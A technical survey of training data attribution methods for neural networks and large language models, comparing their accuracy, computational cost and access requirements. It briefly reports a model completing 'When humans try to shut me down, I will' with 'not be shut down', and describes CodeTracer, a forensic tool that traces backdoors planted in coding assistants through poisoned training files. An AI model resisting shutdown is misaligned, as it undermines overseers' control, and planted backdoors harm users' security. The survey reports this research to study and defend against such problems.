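TRAK avoids most of the retraining by replacing the network with a simpler model. A network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters when they are close to their trained values. Park and colleagues therefore treat the network as a logistic regression that takes as input the gradient of the network's output on each example, instead of the example. Logistic regression has an accurate formula for the leave-one-out effect, based on the Newton step.

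These gradients have one entry per parameter, so TRAK makes each one much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the products between gradients that the formula needs. TRAK then averages the scores over a handful of separately trained models. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of paired sentences, Park and colleagues matched the LDS of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

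Compressing the gradients can make TRAK much less accurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) tests the approximations separately. After the linear approximation, and after the approximate leave-one-out formula, the lists of the most influential examples still overlapped with the true lists by about 75% to 80%. TRAK found the single most helpful example in 68% of cases when gradients were compressed to 1,350 numbers, but in only 26% when they were compressed to 450.

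### STRIDE

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the subsets of datamodels but replace the retrained models with small adjustments to a single trained model. They assign every training example to several random subsets and learn one adjustment, called a steering operator, for each subset. The operator reads the model's activations at one layer and shifts its output:

$$\tilde{o}_k(x) = o(x) + B(h_x)\,a_k$$

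Here $o(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$ before conversion to probabilities, and $h_x$ are the activations. $B$ is a small network that all subsets share, and $a_k$ is a matrix specific to subset $k$. Training rewards an operator for improving predictions on its own subset and penalises it for changing predictions on other examples. A third term encourages the effects of the subsets to add up.

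To attribute a query, STRIDE applies each subset's operator and measures how much the loss on the query falls. It then gives each training example a score, so that the scores in each subset add up to the drop measured for that subset. The largest experiment had only about 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million examples, so many different sets of scores would fit. STRIDE picks one in which nearly all scores are zero. If only 50 examples mattered and their effects added up exactly, the theory suggests that roughly 617 subsets would be enough to identify them.

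The operators are computed without retraining any model, so experiments have to test whether they imitate retraining. Dagli and colleagues pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and measured an LDS between 0.158 and 0.179. This was higher than for the other methods they ran, including LoGRA (0.113 to 0.127), which computes influence functions from compressed gradients. But a rank correlation of 0.17 is still weak. In a second test, they trained the model for a few extra steps on the top-ranked examples and compared the result with training on random ones. The differences were tiny and did not all have the same sign.

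They also fine-tuned a small model on text that included copies of mathematics problems from a benchmark, then checked whether attribution could find the copies. STRIDE found 33% of them and LoGRA found 62%. Together the two methods found 74%, so STRIDE finds some copies that LoGRA misses.

One of STRIDE's published examples is hard to believe. A 7-billion-parameter model completed "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with "not be shut down", and the method's top-ranked document was advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown. Anthropic found a similar overlap in words but not meaning when it ran influence functions on a small model.

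### TracIn, unrolling and SOURCE

Methods that follow the run start from a simpler calculation. When a model takes a gradient step on an example, the query changes by roughly the step size times the product of two gradients, that of the query and that of the example's loss. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up these products over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

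$$\sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $B$ is the number of examples in a batch. TracIn needs no Hessian and no retraining, but it doesn't account for how later training alters the effect of an earlier update.

The influence formula assumes that training has finished, so it can misestimate the effect of removing an example when training stops early. Suppose a single parameter is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. It starts at 0 and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.2, using all four numbers each time. It moves to 0.8 and then to 1.44, still far from the minimum at 4. If the 10 had a weight of zero in both steps, the parameter would end at 0.555. The true effect of removing the 10 is therefore $-0.885$, whereas the formula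 gives $-2.14$.

The 10 raises the parameter by $0.2 \times 10/4 = 0.5$ in the first step and by $0.2 \times 9.2/4 = 0.46$ in the second. TracIn adds these and predicts that removing the 10 changes the parameter by $-0.96$. This overestimates the effect because the second step partly undoes the first increase, since the other numbers raise the parameter less when it is already higher. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, only 80% of the first increase remains, so the corrected sum is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.86$, which is close to the true effect.

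Making this correction at every step is called unrolling. In general, an effect on the parameters that exists before step $t$ is multiplied by $I - \eta_t H_t$ during the step, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The estimated effect of removing an example is then

$$\sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \big[(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\big] \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

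where the sum runs over the steps whose batch contained $z$, and $\theta_T$ are the final parameters. TracIn leaves out the product in square brackets, and uses the query's gradient at each checkpoint instead of at the end.

A long run has hundreds of thousands of such factors. SOURCE, a method that Bae, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, approximates them by dividing the run into a few segments. It treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each segment, so each segment needs only one calculation. SOURCE can therefore handle unfinished training and training in several stages, but it loses accuracy if the curvature changes a lot within a segment.

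If the run on the four numbers continued to the minimum, the unrolled estimate would settle at $-1.5$, the value the influence formula gives there. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove more generally that the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions of the loss. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that the run ends in a local minimum, but it allows the loss to have more than one minimum. In a small regression experiment, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training.

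### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and treats the entire training run as a function from these weights to the query. The derivative of this function, called a metagradient, gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight. Removing a set of examples reduces their weights to zero, so the predicted effect is minus the sum of their derivatives.

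The calculation runs backwards from the final parameters. At each step, it computes how much the example weights used in that step affected the query, then passes the query's sensitivity back to the previous step. For the four numbers, the query is the parameter itself, so the sensitivity starts at 1 and the second step contributes 0.46 for the 10. Moving back one step multiplies the sensitivity by 0.8, so the first step contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all four numbers, and one pass would also be enough for a million numbers.

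Running backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, and saving all of those states takes far too much storage. *GUILD* (2026), an application of MAGIC to robot training data, explains that an algorithm called REPLAY makes the memory requirement practical. REPLAY stores only a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. The number it stores grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Engstrom and colleagues introduced REPLAY in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) and used it on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

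MAGIC very accurately predicts the effect of removing a small amount of training data. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data and measured an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. The predicted changes were also the right size. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full dataset and the true effect is not linear.

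The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only the training after that, but then the data from those early steps gets no score. The language model results cover only fine-tuning from a fixed pretrained model, so they don't show which pretraining documents shaped a behaviour.

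The other limit is that each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on CIFAR-10, this was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But 500 queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while the computation needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises with the number of queries.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by combining queries, since one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of them. Someone who wants to explain flattery in general could average the loss over hundreds of flattering replies and attribute the average in one pass. To recover separate scores for each query, their method, SPELL, uses a small number of informative combinations and estimates the rest. With 50 passes for 500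 queries, SPELL had an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 passes. On a small language model, the figures were 0.39 and 0.995. SPELL was more accurate than the other low-computation methods, but well under half as accurate as the full computation.

### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of a different unrolling method, which doesn't need a backward pass for each query. To find the true effect of an example at one training step, they removed it from that step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and recorded the change in a validation loss.

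A large part of the error came from using the wrong update rule. The standard unrolling formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. An example's effect therefore persists in these averages as well as in the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that tracks the effect through both the averages and the parameters. The rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B.

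Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, while rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. Each step adds error, and larger steps add more, so the total grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. When Deng and colleagues increased the learning rate of a small image classifier from 0.00001 to 0.001, the correlation of even the corrected formula fell from 0.79 to 0.21. The correlation was nearly perfect at every learning rate for examples used in the last few steps. These results suggest that scores for data seen late, as in fine-tuning, are more reliable than scores for data seen early in a long run.

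Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In small image classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so the estimates could help flag unreliable scores.

Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. It follows the actual optimiser, so it avoids the AdamW problem, but it also relies on a straight-line approximation. Its much better results are probably partly due to the smooth training procedures that Ilyas and Engstrom chose. The LDS also concerns the combined effect of removing many examples, while Deng and colleagues looked at one example in one step.

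### Current scores

The table gives LDS figures for the main methods. Ilyas and Engstrom measured the figures for Gemma-2B and for TRAK and EK-FAC. The figures for SPELL and the other MAGIC results come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest come from Dagli and colleagues. AirRep learns to predict influence from a model's representations of the texts.

| Method | Model and data | LDS |
|---|---|---|
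| MAGIC | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% removed | 0.91 |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | GPT-2-style model (92M), fine-tuned on short stories, 1% removed | 0.995 |
| SPELL, 50 passes for 500 queries | The same GPT-2-style model, 1% removed | 0.39 |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% removed | about 0.25 |
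| STRIDE | Nanochat (1.38B), pretraining | 0.17 |
| STRIDE | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0.24 |
| AirRep | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0.23 |
| TracIn | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0.09 |

Figures are comparable only when the model, the training data and the share of that data removed are the same. The gap between MAGIC and TRAK also partly reflects the choice of test. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness in training and asked what would have happened in one particular run, while TRAK is designed to predict the average over many runs. The difference between 0.25 and more than 0.9 is still too large to dismiss. No method in the table scores above 0.2 for pretraining.

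### When two runs on the same data differ

Random starting parameters and batch order make retrained models differ even when the training data is the same. Ilyas and Engstrom split an attribution method's expected squared error into two parts. One is the gap between the method's prediction and the average result across runs, which a better method can reduce. The other is the spread of individual runs around that average, which no method can predict from the data.

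Randomness between training runs limits how high an LDS can go. If it causes as much variation as the choice of subset does, even a perfect prediction of each subset's average result has a Pearson correlation of only 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging ten runs per subset raises the limit to 0.95 but requires ten times as many training runs.

The problem is worse for single examples. Suppose removing an example changes a loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to make the difference twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this noise is why influence functions often seem to fail leave-one-out tests. On this view, the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found after retraining from scratch are partly due to noise and don't prove that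 the estimates are wrong on average.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove random variation between training runs by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Their approach suits questions about one existing model, such as which documents made it flatter its users. A developer can't use it to determine whether a new model, trained without those documents, would also flatter its users.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the opposite approach and explain the whole range of possible outcomes. They define an example's influence as the difference between the query's distribution over runs that include the example and its distribution over runs that don't. This difference can be measured as a change in the mean, which is what the LDS tests, as a change in the variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If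 four runs all give 4 with an example, and give 2, 2, 6 and 6 without it, removing the example leaves the mean unchanged, so an attribution method that compares only means would give it a score of zero. But the variance rises from 0 to 4, and the Wasserstein distance is 2.

To estimate these differences without retraining on every altered dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data. They use unrolling or influence functions to estimate how removing training examples would change each model, shift the model by that amount, and compare the shifted models with the originals. In a regression task with one input, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training images whose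 removal would make results more similar across runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

The experiments used small models, and the method needs several trained models, whereas a developer usually has only one full-scale run of a large language model. The distinction still matters for rare behaviour, because a document might leave a model's average tendency to flatter unchanged while making an occasional very sycophantic run much more likely.

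## The cost of attribution on large language models

The methods that best predict the results of retraining need at least as much extra computation as one training run, and hardly anyone has the resources to do this for the pretraining of a large model. Influence functions need only the finished model, but nobody can compute them exactly for a model that large.

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, or $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. At two bytes per entry, it would fill 128 million one-terabyte drives. A single gradient has 8 billion entries and takes up 16 GB. A corpus of 160 billion tokens contains about 312 million passages of 512 tokens, so storing one gradient per passage would take about 5 million terabytes.

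Recomputing the gradients for every query avoids storing them but takes about as much computation as one epoch of training (a full pass through the data). Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduces the storage needed for the same corpus to about 41 TB. Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian and usually compress the gradients, and some also skip most of the passages.

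### Kronecker-factored curvature

Koh and Liang solved for the product $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ iteratively, without forming the Hessian $H$. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues point out that an accurate answer often needs thousands of steps. They instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

EK-FAC uses the structure of a network's layers. A typical layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights at one token is the outer product $g a^\top$, so the entry for each weight is one number from $a$ times one number from $g$.

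The older method K-FAC makes two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent, so the Gauss–Newton matrix splits into one block per layer. It also assumes that a layer's activations are statistically independent of its gradients, which splits each block in two:

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top \otimes g g^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[g g^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

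The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block has $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so only $A$ and $S$ need to be inverted, and their inverses can be reused for every query.

K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and half of the tokens have an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1, while the other half have an activation of 1 and a gradient of 3. The true curvature is the average of $(3 \times 1)^2$ and $(1 \times 3)^2$, which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation, 5, by the average squared gradient, also 5, and gets 25. Without damping, the influence score would be 36% of its correct value.

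EK-FAC corrects this error by measuring the average squared gradient separately along each direction that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$). The example has only one direction, so EK-FAC gets the correct value of 9. In the larger layer it measures 67 million curvatures, one for every weight. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each curvature.

EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, and its directions are approximate. Some researchers also leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests this on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out the attention layers reduced scoring time by about a quarter but lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

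### Compressing the gradients

TRAK compresses gradients with a random matrix, a technique called random projection, but the size of this matrix becomes a problem on large models. Choe and colleagues calculate that compressing 8 billion entries to about 4,000 requires a 128 TB matrix.

The LoGRA method compresses $a$ and $g$ separately before multiplying them. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, it could reduce each vector to 64 numbers. Their outer product would have 4,096 entries instead of 67 million, and the two projection matrices would have 1.3 million entries in total. LoGRA never has to hold the full gradient in memory. The compressed gradients are also small enough that the curvature can be computed directly from them, without K-FAC's independence assumption.

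LoGRA loses whatever part of the gradient its projection discards. Choe and colleagues argue that a projection that keeps the high-curvature directions should lose little, because damping already shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions. Projections chosen with K-FAC worked better than random ones on two image datasets, but not on GPT-2, so they used random projections for the larger language models. In tests on models small enough to retrain, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

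Some savings cost no accuracy at all. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a software library that can store $a$ and $g$ for every token instead of the full gradient. For a 512-token passage and the same layer, this takes 10.5 million numbers instead of 67 million. The product of two passages' gradients follows exactly from the stored vectors:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} \big(a_t^\top a'_s\big)\big(g_t^\top g'_s\big)$$

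Here $t$ runs over the tokens of one passage and $s$ over those of the other. For passages longer than about 3,300 tokens, the full gradient takes less space than the vectors. Long passages also make the double sum slow, so the library estimates which method needs less computation for each layer and operation. On average it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

### TrackStar

TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, compresses gradients in much the same way as LoGRA and adds several corrections. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used it to search the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. For each passage or query $z$, TrackStar computes

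$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and the score of a passage is the cosine of the angle between its $G$ and the query's.

The optimiser-state correction divides by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the optimiser's running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Without it, a few parameters with very large gradients could dominate every score. The projection $P$ then reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. It groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks and, within each block, compresses the gradients of the attention weights and of the other weights separately to $64 \times 64$ numbers each.

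The matrix $R$ approximates the curvature of the compressed gradients. Chang and colleagues compute one version from training passages and another from the queries, and mix the two. Their queries are factual prompts built from templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Queries built from the same template share part of their gradient, which can make passages that merely resemble the template rank highly. The query part of $R$ counters this by reducing the weight of the shared part.

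Scoring passages by the cosine between gradients ignores the gradients' lengths, which prevents long, irrelevant passages with large gradients from appearing near the top of every list. But the score no longer estimates how much removing a passage would change the model's behaviour on the query, and a passage with a weak effect in the right direction can outrank one with a strong effect.

TrackStar saves the compressed gradients in an index and reuses them for later queries. The index for 365 million passages took up 87 TB, about twice the 41 TB calculated above. Its size implies four bytes per number. For smaller models, the results levelled off at around 65,536 numbers per passage. For the largest model, they were still improving at that size, but Chang and colleagues stopped there because of the memory required.

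In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a library from the research group EleutherAI that runs several of these methods. To compare the methods, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. The linear datamodeling score was 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar, which compressed each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers in this test. Most of the drop in score therefore comes from giving up the exact derivative through training rather than from compressing gradients.

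### Searching fewer passages

Pre-filtering saves computation by limiting gradient calculations to passages that look promising. Grosse and colleagues chose candidates with TF-IDF, which scores word overlap and gives rare words more weight. A filter that kept 10,000 of 312 million passages would cut the gradient computation by a factor of about 31,000.

A passage that the filter rejects never gets an influence score, however much it affected the model. Choe and colleagues warn that TF-IDF can miss passages that discuss the same thing in different words. This is a serious weakness for large models, because their most influential passages often share the query's theme but not its wording. Filtering by meaning would catch more of these passages, but it still relies on influential text resembling the output.

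Grosse and colleagues also batched queries, compressing their gradients so that many queries could share one pass over the training passages. This avoids a large index, but each new batch needs another pass.

### The cost of an index and the cost of a query

Choe and colleagues measured the speeds of EK-FAC and LoGRA on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text, using one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The table converts these speeds into processor time and money, using their prices of $4 per hour for the processor and $0.03 per hour for each terabyte of storage. It excludes the time taken to fit EK-FAC's curvature.

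| | EK-FAC | LoGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Building the gradient index | no index | 59 hours, $240 |
| Storage | 89 GB (curvature) | 3.5 TB, about $77 a month |
| Scoring 4 queries | 178 hours, $710 | 1.4 hours, $5 |
| Scoring 256 queries | 11,300 hours, $45,000 | 1.8 hours, $7 |

EK-FAC recomputes every training gradient for each batch of four queries. LoGRA only reads its index from disk, and one read can serve hundreds of queries, so 256 queries take little longer than four. A query costs about 3 cents in a large batch but several dollars when run alone.

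The 6,500-fold speed-up that Choe and colleagues report applies only to scoring. Including the time to build the index, LoGRA is about 185 times as fast as EK-FAC for 256 queries, and the advantage grows with every further batch.

Storage becomes the larger expense for a full pretraining corpus. Llama 3's training data contained about 15 trillion tokens. At the same rates, computing the index would cost about $3.5 million, and storing its 52 petabytes would cost nearly $14 million a year. With 65,536 two-byte numbers per passage, storage would fall to about 4 petabytes and $1 million a year.

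Researchers who know their queries in advance can avoid the index. Bergson can process the training data as a stream and save only the scores, which needs little disk space and no compression. It has to process all the data again for any query added later.

### The largest runs

| Run | Model size | Text searched | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC | up to 52 billion | a small part of the pretraining data | — |
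| Chang and colleagues, TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | not stated |
| Choe and colleagues, LoGRA | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | one A100, 59 hours for the index and 1.8 hours for 256 queries |
| Quirke and colleagues, gradient products | 72 billion | — | eight A100s |
| Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC | 14 billion | — | eight A100s |
| Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC | 7 billion | 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data | — |
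| Liu and colleagues, EK-FAC | 110 billion | 262,144 tokens | four H200s, about 91 seconds |

The run on the largest model was a speed test of dattri-LLM that searched only 512 passages, with four queries. At the same speed, processing a billion tokens would take about four days on the four H200s, which have more memory than the A100. A longer run might go somewhat faster, because the measured time includes fitting the curvature.

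The 110-billion-parameter run also used a compressed form of EK-FAC, which shortens $a$ and $g$ to 64 numbers before computing the curvature. Bergson keeps the curvature matrices at full size. In the same tests, it ran out of memory running EK-FAC on models above 7 billion parameters, but could still compute plain gradient products at 110 billion. Results labelled "EK-FAC" can therefore come from quite different approximations.

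Liu and colleagues checked accuracy only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, by removing one passage at a time and retraining. The AdamW version of unrolling, one of the methods they tested, can save time by keeping only a random selection of gradient entries. Keeping 8,192 entries per layer instead of 512 improved the correlation with the retraining results in all three models, but took two to three times as long.

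Quirke and colleagues made MAGIC practical at 7 billion parameters by fine-tuning only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's layers, so the gradients cover only the adapters' parameters. For a run of 10,000 steps, Bergson can also save on the order of 100 intermediate states during training, compared with 13 in the original MAGIC, so it recomputes less on the backward pass.

### Cheap substitutes

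Several much cheaper methods search the training data for text that resembles the output. They don't use gradients, so none of them estimates influence.

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The score of document $D$ is

$$\sum_{w} \text{IDF}(w)\, \frac{n_w (k+1)}{n_w + k\,\big(1 - b + b\,|D|/\bar{D}\big)}$$

The sum runs over the words $w$ of the query, and $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that occur in fewer documents. The word $w$ appears $n_w$ times in the document, which has length $|D|$, and $\bar{D}$ is the average document length. The constants $k$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. With $k = 1.2$ and a document of average length, a word contributes its IDF if it appears once, 1.38 times its IDF if it appears twice, and only 1.96 times its IDF if it appears ten times.

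Embedding search compares texts by meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the search returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with Gecko, an embedding model that produces 768 numbers per text. At four bytes per number, an index of their 365 million passages would take about 1.1 TB.

BM25 and embedding search ignore the subject model, so they return the same list for any two models that give the same answer, even if one of them was not trained on the documents. In Chang and colleagues' tests, both were better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that affect the model's prediction.

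Exact matching can search far more text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages of a model's response that occur word for word in its training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, almost 29 times as many as TrackStar searched. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 TB of solid-state storage and no GPUs.

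OLMoTrace is fast because it sorts the corpus in advance. It lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each position in the response, it looks up all the text from there to the end. That text almost never occurs in full in the corpus, but the longest match for its beginning is in one of the two entries on either side of where it would appear in the list. OLMoTrace then keeps the matches with the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them with BM25.

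The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating a matching training document as a cause of the output. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, and it can learn an idea from a document without copying any of its words. Small changes to the wording also break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on snippets longer than 15 tokens when programmers had renamed the variables. Each new name splits the snippet into shorter matches, which many files share.

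A language model that checks each candidate directly can find matches despite such changes. CodeTracer, from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, uses this approach for coding assistants sabotaged with insecure code planted in their training data. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, it starts from one harmful completion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarises the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names. An embedding search then finds 500 similar training files, and GPT-4.1 checks each for the same unsafe pattern.

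CodeTracer takes about 47 seconds and costs about a third of a dollar per case. At the same price per file, judging all 312 million passages in the example corpus would cost roughly $200,000 per query, so the embedding search is essential. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the planted files, and removing the files it found nearly eliminated the attack. But the judge only decides whether a file contains the pattern, and the patterns tested, such as switching off certificate checks, also occur in ordinary code. The method is better suited to tracing a planted flaw with a recognisable source than a broad habit such as flattery, which may come from millions of ordinary conversations.

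### Who can run these methods

Influence functions use gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights, so people who can use a model only through a company's website or API can't run influence functions on it. Scoring the training examples also requires the training data, which most companies keep private. Developers have the weights and data for their own models, but outsiders have both only for fully open models such as OLMo.

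Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish the weights but not the pretraining data. Choe and colleagues therefore had to use public web text in place of Llama 3's training data, assuming that Llama 3 was trained on most of that text. If a high-scoring passage was not in the training data, it can't have caused the output, and its score only suggests what effect training on it would have.

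MAGIC and SOURCE also need intermediate states from the training run. Quirke and colleagues note that when a model is released only in finished form, researchers can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. TrackStar's optimiser correction needs the optimiser's running averages from the end of training as well as the model's weights.

The substitutes that take less computation don't require the model's weights, but they do require its training data. OLMoTrace needs the complete training corpus, and CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning files and the harmful completion. Anyone can search public web pages for text that resembles a chatbot's answer, but only the developer can check whether those pages were in the training data.

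## Do the examples found account for the behaviour?

Most claims about which training data shaped a large language model come from reading the top-ranked passages and judging whether they look relevant. More recently, researchers have tested the rankings by removing a known source of a behaviour and checking whether attribution finds it, or by changing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model.

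### What the top-ranked passages have in common

In larger models, the top-ranked passages more often share the query's theme, not just its words. Grosse and colleagues also found that many passages contributed to each query, which suggests that the models weren't just repeating a few of them.

Word order still mattered a lot, even in the large models. A passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. For example, a passage that names a composer and then an opera would barely affect a query that names the opera first. Sindlinger and colleagues take the study as evidence that surface features affect influence scores more than meaning does.

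In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models reason by looking up answers they have seen. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and worked through 40 mathematical ones step by step. Both models calculated the slope of a line. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations.

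The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. However, the top 100 documents for a question about slope usually included several that gave the method, as a formula or as code.

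A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to have a similar influence on answers to slope questions with other numbers. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in three of their four combinations of model and task, but not for factual questions. Individual documents also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures from many documents instead of retrieving stored solutions.

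The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so the most influential document for a given fact may well have been missing from it. Ruis and colleagues also didn't retrain either model without the top-ranked pretraining documents. In a smaller check, though, they removed highly influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

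### Removing a property from the training data

A passage can score highly because it shares something with the query other than the property a researcher cares about. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore built a test in which they knew the source of the behaviour. They chose a grammatical construction, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on a filtered corpus, from which they had removed every sentence containing the construction. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked whether influence functions, applied to the full model, ranked the removed sentences highly.

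The models were versions of GPT-2, trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each query was a pair of sentences, and a model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million sampled training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one. The last three columns of the table show the share of the top ten sentences that contained the construction. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

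| Construction | Example pair | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Queries kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
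| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |

K-FAC did best on every construction, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%. The filtered model kept most of its ability with "there are" sentences, partly because the filter caught only about 78% of them.

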